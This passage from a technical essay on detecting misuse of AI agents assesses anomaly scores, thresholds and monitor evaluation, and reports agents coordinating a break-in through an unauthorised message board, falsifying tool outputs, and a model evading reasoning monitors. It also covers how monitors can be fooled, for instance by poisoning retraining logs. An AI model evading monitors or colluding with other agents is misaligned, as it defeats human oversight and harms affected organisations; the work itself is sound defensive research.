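| Read, mask, format, email | 9.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Read, format, save | 6.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Read, format, email (theft) | 6.4 | 2.0 | 11.0 |

When a model scores each call alone, the honest partner report looks more unusual than the theft because it is longer. A model that also takes the previous call into account gives all three sessions the same score, since emailing and saving are equally common after formatting. The model can separate the sessions only if it keeps the names in memory, and the email then contributes 10 of the theft's 11 bits.

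Recording one flag per tool for the whole session would also catch this theft, because emailing without masking names is an unusual combination. But if the thief had the agent mask the names after sending the email, the session would have the same flags as an honest partner report.

A model that conditions on the previous two calls would be enough here. If formatting took ten calls instead of one, the model would need the previous eleven, whereas a hidden unit can stay on for as long as necessary. However, wake-sleep would have to discover such a unit on its own, and a modern autoregressive network can also learn to retain information over many calls, with no recognition gap.

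*TRACEAEGIS* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case from a security exercise at a technology company. The target was an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities in five stages, ending with a run-time check and then a report. Testers manipulated it into writing the report before the check. All five stages still took place, but in the wrong order. TraceAegis, a detector that learns the usual order of calls from normal sessions, found 132 of the 140 path anomalies in the exercise.

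### Averaged embeddings of agent plans

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) tested a variational autoencoder, a close relative of the Helmholtz machine, on AI agents' plans and found it inadequate. The normal plans came from two public collections. GPT-5 created the anomalous ones by inserting one to three out-of-place steps, such as checking for phone mast maintenance in a plan to change a customer's phone contract. The autoencoder caught 57% of the anomalous plans with a precision of 0.86, for an F1 score of 0.69.

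Trajectory Guard, Advani's alternative, reached an F1 of 0.92. It is a recurrent autoencoder that reads a plan's steps in order, compresses them into 128 numbers and reconstructs the sequence from those numbers. A separate network turns the user's task into another 128 numbers. Training reduces the reconstruction error and also moves each task's numbers closer to those of its own plan than to those of other plans. All the training plans were normal, but Advani used artificial anomalies to choose the threshold.

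The comparison does not show that variational autoencoders in general are unsuitable, because the one tested had much less information. Its input was the average of the embeddings of all the steps, which discards their order. One abnormal step in ten shifts that average by only a tenth of the step's distance from normal. The input also left out the task, even though a plan that suits one task can be wrong for another.

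Advani also trained versions of Trajectory Guard on each half of the objective separately. The version trained only on reconstruction, which used the order of the steps but not the task, had an F1 of 0.75, and the version trained only to match plans to tasks had 0.82. These figures come from a different set of test plans, but they suggest that the order of the steps helps only a little without the task. A fair test of a Helmholtz machine would therefore give it every step in sequence and a description of the task.

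Trajectory Guard's F1 fell from 0.96 on plans of two to five steps to 0.87 on plans of eleven or more, which Advani attributes to compressing every plan, whatever its length, into 128 numbers. It caught 86% and 92% of the cases in two outside collections of failures and attacks, but neither collection contained normal sessions, so these tests didn't measure false alarms.

### Adding up surprise over a session

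*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes the existing system most like a step-by-step Helmholtz score. The system learns only from healthy runs. A recurrent network with fixed random connections predicts a numerical description of the agent's next step, and the prediction error measures how surprising that step is. Only the output weights need fitting, which takes 1.7 seconds.

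The monitor then accumulates surprise over the session with a method called CUSUM:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − κ),

where z_t is the standardised surprise of step t and κ is a small allowance. Ordinary steps have a z of about 0, so the total stays near zero. With κ = 0.5, ten consecutive steps with a z of 1.5 raise the total to 10, although none of them is remarkable alone. This could help with an agent that copies a few customer records at every step, provided that the features register the copying.

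The monitor keeps separate totals for the step's text, the language model's uncertainty and the action data, and uses the largest. This rule accounted for most of the monitor's advantage. When Dubey applied the same rule to a fully trained recurrent network, it did better than the network with random connections. A Helmholtz machine could keep a separate total for each group of flags, so that 2,000 flags for words would not outweigh four flags for the recipient.

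Dubey tested the monitors on 2,823 agent runs. A monitor fitted to one language model's runs was near chance on another's, with an AUROC of 0.527. Refitting it to healthy runs of the new model raised this to 0.885. On two benchmarks from other researchers, the AUROC was 0.745 and 0.779, but at a 5% false alarm rate the monitor caught only 4.8% and 31.1% of the bad runs. On the first benchmark, 61% of failures ended within three steps of starting, which leaves little time for surprise to build up, as would a theft carried out in two tool calls.

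On ATBench, the second benchmark, the monitor caught 51% of cases where an agent used excessive privileges, but only 4% of cases where an agent gave inaccurate information. It therefore works better on what agents do than on what they write, which is encouraging for detecting misuse. However, most of Dubey's own test cases were failures such as loops and tool errors.

For those failures, a simple check can be better than any anomaly score. Dubey wrote a program that recalculates an agent's stated total from the tool results the agent received. On one set of runs, the program caught 60% of failures and flagged none of the 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54% and flagged 17% of the healthy runs. If a provider can state a rule that a correct session must follow, such as "mask names before emailing", it should check that rule directly.

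### Whether a score measures the person or the behaviour

In *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, Angdembay (2026) studied what drives surprisal scores in a similar setting, using CERT, a dataset of simulated daily employee activity logs with scripted incidents of misuse. The text for each day gives a profile of the employee (such as their role and simulated personality), then their activity. Angdembay trained a language model on the days of employees with no recorded misuse and used its average surprisal per token as the anomaly score.

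Angdembay used the same predictions to compute this average over all tokens, over the profile alone and over the activity alone. The table shows the AUROC for detecting days of misuse. The last column compares each of the 70 insiders' misuse days only with that person's own normal days.

| Tokens in the average | Compared with everyone's normal days | Compared with the insider's own normal days |
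|---|---|---|
| All | 0.663 | 0.684 |
| Profile | 0.464 | 0.523 |
| Activity | 0.843 | 0.851 |

Much of the full score therefore came from how hard an employee's profile was to predict, which provided almost no information about misuse. Averaging the score over only the activity tokens improved the within-person ranking for 58 of the 70 insiders.

The activity score still depended on who the employee was. When Angdembay swapped in another employee's profile and left the activity unchanged, the activity's surprisal rose by about 0.22 bits per token. The language model did not show this effect before it was trained on the logs. This dependence can be useful, because an accountant opening a payroll file is less surprising than an engineer opening one, but a reviewer needs to know about it.

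In AI traffic, the account, the customer's company and the agent's language model play the part of the profile. A Helmholtz machine could take them as inputs and, as with a prompt's language, leave their bits out of the score, which would then be

−log₂ P(calls | account, company, language model).

Angdembay's results are also a reason to be cautious about using hidden units to explain an alarm. The five internal features that stood out most on misuse days helped the language model predict activity, but no more on those days than on matched normal days. One feature got 83% of its activation from a single employee. Similarly, a hidden unit in a Helmholtz machine that is often on in suspicious sessions might represent one customer rather than a type of misuse.

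### How much the features and the test matter

Zavrak's comparison also suggests that the choice of model matters less than the choice of features. Three graph neural networks, which represent calls as linked points, had AUROCs of 0.891 to 0.917 on RAS-Eval, and a plain network without the links reached 0.896. XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, did best with 0.975, using averages and maximum values of the same embeddings. Modeling how calls relate to each other added almost nothing on these attacks, so a Helmholtz machine's hidden causes might not add much either.

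How the data was split affected the results more than the architecture did. With metadata alone, the AUROC was 0.898 when Zavrak split the sessions randomly into training and test sets, but 0.640 when the test sessions came from tasks the detector had never seen. Different tasks use different tools, so with the random split, the detector could recognise tasks instead of attacks. Even with content features, the random split raised the AUROC from 0.891 to 0.992.

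Zavrak also pretrained a network on normal sessions to reduce the number of labelled attacks it needed, but this didn't work. With labels for 10% of the sessions, the AUROC was 0.686 with pretraining and 0.800 without it. The pretraining taught the network to recognise altered copies of the same session rather than to learn a likelihood, so the result doesn't rule out a Helmholtz score. It is still evidence against assuming that a representation learned from normal sessions will be suitable for detecting attacks.

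All these figures may be too high, because the attacked sessions came from a single language model and the normal ones from eight. A detector that reads content could have learned to recognise that model's style.

A detector can also perform worse when agents use tools that were not in its training data. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained a recurrent network on sequences of tool names from synthetic agent sessions, together with ten general features such as session length. Its AUROC was 0.936 when all the tools were in the training data and 0.674 when they replaced every name with a marker for an unknown tool. A simple classifier using only the ten general features stayed at 0.830. Adding tool names to that classifier helped when most of the tools were in the training data, but made no clear difference when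 about half were new.

The network did badly because the marker never occurred in training, so the weights attached to it were untrained. When Abbasi and colleagues replaced 20% of the tool names with the marker during training, the AUROC with no known tools rose to 0.794, and the result with known tools did not get worse. The builder of a Helmholtz machine could take the same precaution by including an "unknown tool" flag and setting it at random in some of the training sessions. This should reduce the effect of connecting a new system, such as the one that contains the COBOL module.

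Detectors did even worse when moved to a different environment. Five detectors trained on the artificial sessions scored between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing, on recorded runs from another benchmark, AgentDojo. The same types of detector scored 0.74 to 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo itself. These detectors learned from labelled attacks, but Dubey's monitor, which learned only from healthy runs, also had trouble when the language model changed. A provider should therefore fit a Helmholtz machine to its own current traffic instead of a public benchmark.

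### Labels, templates and language models at run time

TraceAegis, the detector from the security exercise, turns normal sessions into templates. It arranges an agent's tools in levels by the order in which they occur and splits each session into short paths through these levels. A language model summarises the conditions for each path, for example, that knee or arm pain leads to an orthopaedics appointment. To judge a new session, TraceAegis checks whether each path has occurred before. If so, a language model checks whether its conditions hold.

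In tests on an agent that directs patients to hospital departments, the best version caught 96% of anomalies, and its accuracy implies that it flagged about 3% of normal sessions. On an agent for purchase requests, it caught all 150 sessions with a new and malicious sequence of calls. When the sequence was familiar but the content was wrong, such as a request sent to the wrong division, it caught 64 to 130 of 150 sessions, depending on the language model. Both agents had fixed workflows, whereas a coding agent produces harmless new paths every day. A score in bits can distinguish a slightly unusual path from a bizarre one, while a template only matches or fails.

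In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on about 60,000 labelled sessions, half of them with an artificial error such as a wrong tool call, a pointless loop or carrying on after the task was finished. The model's average F1 score over normal and anomalous sessions was 82%, compared with 70% without this training. It identified the exact faulty step in 54% of cases, compared with 6% before. On a kind of task missing from its training data, this rate was 38%. TrajAD looks for mistakes in procedure, so these results don't show how well it would detect attacks.

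| Detector | Labelled anomalies | Templates | Language model at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis | No | Yes, for each workflow | Yes, to check conditions |
| TrajAD | Yes, artificial errors | No | Yes |
| Trajectory Guard | Only to set the threshold | No | No, but a small text encoder |
| Zavrak's classifiers | Yes | No | No, but a small text encoder |
| Angdembay's detectors | Only to exclude known insiders | No | Yes |
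| Dubey's monitor | No | No | No |
| Helmholtz machine for sequences (untested) | No | No | No, if it uses flags |

A Helmholtz machine would need as little as Dubey's monitor does, but the monitor is simpler and quicker to fit. The Helmholtz machine's possible advantage is that its hidden causes can combine and persist over many steps, as in the example of the masked names. A builder should include Dubey's monitor in any comparison to test whether that advantage is real.

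### Call, session or group of agents

According to the review *LLM4Log*, detectors for computer logs commonly divide the log into sessions or time windows and score or label each one. This can miss an attack spread across many agents and several days, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents coordinated that attack through an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary of the same title that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the board and about 700 joined the attack. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) notes that the agents pursued goals that none could have achieved alone.

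The investigation didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or test anomaly scores, so we can only infer what a detector would have found. Some individual calls to another company's systems might have stood out. Leaving a message in internal storage probably wouldn't have, because agents read and write files all the time.

A whole session provides more evidence. When an agent turns from its assigned exercise to a joint project with other agents, its hidden state changes in a way to which a sequence model could assign a low likelihood. But this works only if such sessions are missing from the training logs. Greenblatt notes that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May, two months before the attack. A detector fitted to the logs from those months might have learned to treat the boards as normal.

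The clearest sign was probably in the agents' combined behavior, since agents in separate sandboxes should act independently once the model has accounted for their tasks. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of using a certain storage location in a given hour. If one agent uses it, its score rises by 6.6 bits, which isn't remarkable. If 20 agents use it in the same hour, each agent's score still rises by only 6.6 bits, but the probability of exactly 20 independent agents doing so is about 2.4 × 10⁻²⁰, which is a score of 65 bits.

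A Helmholtz machine could represent such a connection with an extra hidden unit at the top, shared by all sessions in the same hour. The builder could then compare the score of the sessions together with the sum of their separate scores:

shared information = sum of F(each session) − F(all sessions together).

If recognition is accurate, this difference is large when one common cause explains many sessions better than separate causes do. The cause is often innocent. For example, connecting the old invoicing system would change hundreds of sessions at once. A reviewer would need a list of recent releases and new connections to rule out such explanations. The provider would also have to choose whether to group agents by customer, task or shared storage.

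All three units depend on an accurate log. Greenblatt reports that more than 7% of the transcripts contained tool outputs that agents had deliberately falsified, although the examples the investigators saw were obvious tests. A detector should therefore take its data from a point the agents can't alter. TraceAegis, for instance, reads calls from a gateway between the agent and its tools.

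## Setting the alarm threshold and testing the detector

The builder of a detector has to choose its alarm threshold mainly from ordinary traffic, because confirmed cases of misuse are few.

### Choosing the threshold

Suppose a provider handles 10 million events a day and has enough reviewers to examine 200 alarms. The builder could proceed as follows:

1. Train the machine on traffic from January and February.
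2. Score the traffic from March, which the machine has never seen.
3. Set the threshold so that an average of 200 March events a day score above it.
4. Leave the machine and the threshold unchanged, and score the traffic from April together with misuse sessions that testers have staged.
5. Count the alarms per day and the share of staged sessions that the detector catches.

The periods are in chronological order because a detector in use always scores traffic newer than its training data. A random split would put the same tasks in the training and test sets, and that overlap made Zavrak's detectors look much better than they were on new tasks.

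In this example, 20 events in a million set off an alarm. The false positive rate is lower, because March contains some real misuse and a good detector gives it high scores. If 80 of the 200 daily alarms are misuse, the false positive rate is 12 in a million. Reviewers have to read the highest-scoring March events to find out how many are misuse.

### Why most alarms will be false

Suppose 100 of the 10 million daily events are misuse, and the detector catches 80% of them with a false positive rate of 0.1%. It then raises 80 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so only one alarm in 126 is misuse. In general,

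share of alarms that are misuse = α · D / [α · D + (1 − α) · F],

where α is the share of events that are misuse, D is the share of misuse the detector catches, and F is the false positive rate. The table keeps D at 80%.

| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 0.08% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 7% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 44% |
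| 0.0008% | 80 | 50% |

The false positive rate has to fall to about 8 in a million for half the alarms to be true. Catching more misuse hardly helps, because at a false positive rate of 0.1%, 99% of the alarms would be false even if the detector caught all 100 cases.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works through a similar calculation for a small computer network. The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the accuracy of the test while ignoring how rare the event is. The network produced a million log records a day and had two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even with a perfect detection rate, the false positive rate had to be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of the alarms to be true. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms were true.

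Even an alarm that is right half the time may not be reliable enough. Axelsson cites studies of operators in power stations and paper mills, which suggest that most people would lose faith in such an alarm. Reviewers whose whole job is to look for misuse may be more patient, but this is a guess.

Two early anomaly detectors in Axelsson's comparison had false positive rates at least ten times the target. A hidden Markov model came close to the target on the system calls of a few UNIX programs. This result is more encouraging for agents with fixed workflows than for a coding agent.

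In 2010, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson argued in *Outside the Closed World* that machine learning is better at recognising activity like past examples than at finding meaningful novelty. They also stressed that a network operator needs to know what an anomaly means before acting on it. A Helmholtz machine's bit-by-bit breakdown could help the operator work that out.

Scoring whole sessions instead of single calls allows a higher false positive rate for the same share of true alarms. Suppose the 10 million events are tool calls in 500,000 sessions, and the 100 harmful calls occur in 50 of those sessions. One session in 10,000 is misuse, compared with one call in 100,000. The false positive rate at which half the alarms are true therefore rises tenfold, to 80 in a million.

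### Repeated checks of the same session

A detector can lose that advantage if it checks every call and raises an alarm whenever any call exceeds the threshold. False alarms then accumulate, as Gao explains in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026). If an honest session goes through n independent checks, each with a false positive rate of p, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

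If each check has a 5% false alarm rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a normal session is 23% after five checks, 40% after ten and 64% after twenty. Checks within a real session are rarely independent, so these figures may be too high. A builder can avoid assuming independence by recording the highest score in each normal session and setting the threshold from those maxima.

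The threshold also needs enough normal sessions behind it. If the builder uses the highest of n independent normal scores as the threshold, the chance that the true false positive rate exceeds F is (1 − F)ⁿ. Keeping this chance below 5% requires

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F).

Setting the threshold for a 5% false positive rate requires at least 59 normal sessions. A rate of 0.1% requires about 3,000, and a rate of 8 in a million requires about 375,000. A large provider has that many, but a new service may not. The sessions also have to be independent, and 10,000 runs of one customer's nightly script may provide little more information than one run.

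### High AUROC, few detections

Gao audited classifiers that monitor a language model's internal activations. They were trained with labels, so the results don't measure an unsupervised score, but the thresholds came from normal examples in much the way described above. The table shows the AUROC and the share of positive cases caught when the false alarm rate was limited to 5% or 10%.

| What the monitor looks for | AUROC | Caught, 5% limit | Caught, 10% limit |
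|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes user inputs | 0.957 | 64% | 74% |
| Requests the model is about to refuse | 0.935 | 72% | 78% |
| Agents about to follow instructions planted in tool results | 0.922 | 0% | 11% |
| Agents about to fail a web task | 0.874 | No valid threshold | No valid threshold |

In the third row, the monitor ranked individual runs well but caught none of the 38 positive cases at the stricter limit. Part of the gap arises because the AUROC compares single runs, while the threshold had to hold for a whole case, which consisted of ten attempts at the same task. The test also had two fewer positive cases than the minimum Gao had set in advance. For the web tasks, there were only 23 independent normal cases, too few to support even a 10% limit, so the monitor raised no alarms. Reporting this as a false positive rate of zero would be misleading.

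On the planted instructions, another version of the monitor flagged 18.7% of normal cases, although its threshold was meant to flag at most 10%. Gao calculates that a rate this high would occur less than 0.2% of the time if the test cases had come from the same source as the cases used to set the threshold.

A higher AUROC doesn't necessarily mean a better alarm. When Gao retrained the refusal monitor to do well at false positive rates below 10%, its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% limit the monitor caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt for the 5% limit reduced detection from 72% to 57%.

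All of these limits are loose by a provider's standards. On 10 million events a day, a 5% false positive rate produces 500,000 false alarms. Half the alarms would be true at a false positive rate of 8 in a million, and 5% is more than 6,000 times that, so these tests can't show how a monitor would perform at the lower rate.

### Warning before the harm

A detector can also flag the right sessions too late to prevent harm. In the coding agent's log, an alarm before the email leaves would let the provider stop the theft, but an alarm a minute later would only help with the investigation. Both would count as successes in an AUROC computed over whole sessions.

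In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) distinguished detection from early warning for a different failure, in which a language model starts repeating itself and never stops. They marked the token where each loop began, set every monitor's threshold to allow false alarms on 5% of healthy responses, and recorded whether the first alarm came before or after that token.

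The table shows the results for Apertus, an open language model. The last two columns cover only the loops that the monitor caught.

| Monitor | AUROC | Loops caught | First alarm before the loop | Median timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule that flags responses at the length limit | 0.999 | 100% | 0% | 3,276 tokens late |
| Negative log-probability of recent tokens | 0.996 | 100% | 13% | 400 tokens late |
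| Trained probe on activations | 0.999 | 100% | 66% | 172 tokens early |
| Random alarms | 0.890 | 32% | 25% | 985 tokens late |

The length rule had a nearly perfect AUROC because every endless loop ran to the limit, but it could never give advance warning. The probe's success also depended on the language model. On Mistral, another open model, only 26% of the probe's first alarms came before the loop.

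The log-probability monitor, the closest of these to a Helmholtz score, flags unusually probable text because a looping model assigns high probability to each next token. An alarm that flags only improbable text would miss these loops, for the same reason that likelihood models rate simple images as highly probable.

A builder could test whether the detector warns of misuse early enough by marking the call that does the damage in each staged session and counting the alarms that come before it. Reading `customers.csv` happens early enough but is too common to flag by itself. The best time to raise an alarm may be when the agent proposes the email, if the provider can hold the call until a second check finishes. A human reviewer would usually be too slow to do that check.

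The comparison with random alarms is worth copying because, if the damage comes late in a long session, even random alarms will often precede it. Long legitimate sessions may also cross a fixed threshold just by accumulating bits. De Negri and colleagues saw a related effect. Their probes flagged healthy responses more often as the responses got longer.

### When ordinary traffic changes

Suppose normal scores follow a bell curve with an average of 40 bits and a standard deviation of 8. The builder sets the threshold at the 99.9th percentile, which is 64.7 bits. Then a product launch raises the average to 48 bits. The threshold is now 2.09 standard deviations above the average instead of 3.09, so the false positive rate rises from 0.1% to about 1.8%. With 10 million events a day, that is roughly 183,000 daily false alarms instead of 10,000.

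The same launch would multiply false alarms by a larger factor if the threshold were stricter. With a false positive rate of 8 in a million, the threshold would be 74.5 bits, and false alarms would rise nearly 60-fold, from 80 a day to about 4,600. These figures assume that scores follow the bell curve, and real scores may well have more extreme values than it predicts.

The average score can also understate the change. If a tenth of the traffic moves to an average of 60 bits and the rest stays at 40, the overall average rises by only 2 bits. But 2.9% of normal events now exceed the original threshold of 64.7 bits, more than when all the traffic moved by 8 bits. Connecting the old invoicing system with the COBOL module could have this effect. A provider should therefore track alarm counts separately for each tool, customer and language model.

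Recalibration means keeping the machine and recomputing the threshold from recent scores. After the launch that raised every score by 8 bits, the 99.9th percentile is 72.7 bits, and setting the threshold there brings the false positive rate back to 0.1%. However, misuse scoring 70 bits no longer sets off an alarm. If scores have shifted only for the new product's events, it is better to give those events their own threshold and keep the old one for everything else.

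Recalibrating the threshold automatically is risky because a burst of alarms can also come from an attack. A system that adjusts its threshold to produce 200 alarms a day will still produce only 200 during an attack. Reviewers should look at a sample of the new alarms before anyone raises the threshold.

A drop in alarms can also mean that the detector is giving less warning. When De Negri and colleagues tried their monitors on prompts from new sources, false alarms fell below 1%, but some of the probes also gave much less warning. On Llama, 20% of first alarms came before the loop, down from 59%. Staging a few misuse sessions every week would reveal this kind of decline.

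### Misuse in the training logs

Retraining the machine on recent traffic lets it learn the new product, so the product's scores fall and the threshold doesn't need to be raised. But the machine also learns any misuse in that traffic, and Axelsson warned that an attacker could use this to teach a system that illegitimate activity is normal.

The effect is easy to estimate. Suppose a share r of the training events follows one pattern of misuse, and the machine learns a hidden cause for it. An event x of this kind then scores at most

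−log₂ r − log₂ P(x | pattern).

Suppose one kind of theft scored 75 bits before retraining, well above the threshold of 64.7. Once the machine has learned the pattern, encoding the theft's details takes 38 bits. If one event in 100,000 is such a theft, identifying the pattern takes another 16.6 bits, so the new score is 54.6 bits and the theft no longer triggers the alarm. At ten times the volume it would score 51.3 bits, so an attacker who steals more often looks more normal. A small machine might not use a hidden unit for such a rare pattern, in which case the score would fall less.

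Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole an AI access key from a company's software vendor and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations and work on a shop for stolen payment card data. A detector retrained every week on the latest traffic could have learned from these sessions before anyone discovered them. A score conditioned on the account might have helped, because the thieves' work probably looked unlike the key's usual traffic.

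Attackers can also adapt quickly. According to Anthropic, a Russian espionage group had AI agents test its malware against security products and rebuild it until it went undetected. Attackers could use a similar loop to search for sessions that stay below the threshold, if they could see which sessions had set off alarms.

Several precautions seem sensible, although untested for this kind of detector. A provider could wait a month or two before training on new traffic, and leave out accounts it has banned in the meantime. It could limit how many sessions any one account contributes. It could also keep the old machine and score each event with both versions. An event whose score drops sharply after retraining belongs to a pattern that has recently become common, and a reviewer can check whether the cause is a new product or a new kind of misuse. An attacker who spreads the work over many accounts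 and increases it slowly would still be hard to catch this way.

### What providers already use

Published misuse monitoring systems mostly use trained classifiers and language models. Anthropic combines human review with prompted or fine-tuned versions of Claude, each of which looks for a specific type of violation in real time.

OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, from August 2025, describes a two-stage system against biological weapons. A fast classifier flags conversations about biology, and a reasoning model then checks whether their content is dangerous. In tests, the classifier found 96% of the biology conversations, and 74% of the conversations it flagged were about biology. On deliberately difficult examples, the reasoning model caught 84% of the dangerous content, and 65% of its alarms were correct. The 65% figure depends on how much of the test set was dangerous, so it doesn't predict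 the share of correct alarms in live traffic, where dangerous content is presumably much rarer.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, published in January 2026, describes a similar arrangement. A lightweight probe on Claude's activations screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. Because the probe's alarms lead to another check instead of a refusal, more false positives are acceptable at this stage. The whole system adds about 1% to the computation. During a month of live traffic, it refused 0.05% of harmless queries, a rate that would still mean about 5,000 wrong refusals a day on 10 million daily queries.

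Providers also monitor agents. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI checked tens of millions of its internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 sessions, or at most one in 10,000, set off moderate alerts, which is about seven a day. Many of these came from deliberate tests, and none reached the highest level. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but this check can't cover cases that nobody noticed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes extending misalignment monitoring to all external use of that model with tools, at "significant compute cost".

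Anthropic acknowledges that such classifiers can miss unanticipated harms, and that having people read the unflagged traffic is impractical and raises privacy concerns. It therefore has a language model summarise individual interactions and then summarise the summaries, which can reveal operations such as click farms that look harmless one interaction at a time. An earlier Anthropic tool, Clio, studies patterns of use across many conversations, and Axios' *Anthropic's new weapon to detect abuse* (2024) notes that it can detect new threat actors. A Helmholtz machine would have to compete with these methods, which describe traffic in words, whereas it produces a score in bits.

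An unsupervised score might be most useful for choosing which unflagged sessions get a closer look. In the earlier example, the detector raised 80 true and 10,000 false alarms a day. If a language model then kept 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, reviewers would receive a manageable 72 true and 100 false alarms a day. The 1% error rate may be optimistic, though, because the detector selects the strangest harmless events.

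The score should supplement the existing classifiers, not decide which events reach them. If it filtered events, the classifiers would never see the 20% of misuse that scores as normal. The score could also be used alongside monitors that read an agent's written reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade such monitors when testers told it to. A score computed only from tool calls doesn't depend on that reasoning, although an agent could try to keep its actions looking ordinary.

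### Baselines and the final test

A Helmholtz machine is worth running only if it finds misuse that simpler methods miss. The comparison should include at least these:

- **Feature counts**, such as the length of the session, the number of flags set and the number of outside calls. The near-perfect length rule shows how well such a trivial feature can do on a badly designed test.
- **Independent flags**, which adds up the rarity of each flag without any hidden causes. If this does as well as the Helmholtz machine, the hidden units are contributing nothing.
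- **Language-model surprisal**, averaged over the tokens that describe actions, with customer and account details left out of the average.
- **A trained classifier**, using whatever labelled misuse the provider has. The test should include kinds of misuse that are missing from those labels.

Each method should be allowed the same number of alarms a day. Which sessions each method catches then matters more than how many, because there is no reason to run the Helmholtz machine if it finds only sessions that the classifier already catches. If the classifier catches 90 of 100 staged sessions and the machine catches only 40, but those 40 include eight of the ten that the classifier missed, those eight may justify running both.

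The staged misuse should use the same agents, tools and customers' systems as the ordinary traffic, and each staged session should have a harmless counterpart of similar length. Otherwise, the detector may learn to recognise features of the test instead of misuse. The ordinary traffic used for testing also has to be new to the detector. In an early government test of intrusion detectors, detection fell sharply on unfamiliar attacks while false alarms stayed steady. Axelsson suspected that false alarms stayed steady only because the background traffic hadn't changed between training and testing.

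Gao's procedure also requires the builder to fix the features, model and threshold before testing, use the test data only once, and keep failed runs in the results. The builder should also report results for separate groups. In one of Gao's tests, the false positive rate was 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks involving the chat program Slack.

Estimating how much misuse the detector misses requires many staged sessions. Checking unflagged sessions at random won't work, because if one event in 100,000 is misuse, a random sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain none. Even 100 staged sessions give only a rough estimate. If the detector catches 80 of them, the true detection rate for that kind of misuse could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 87%.
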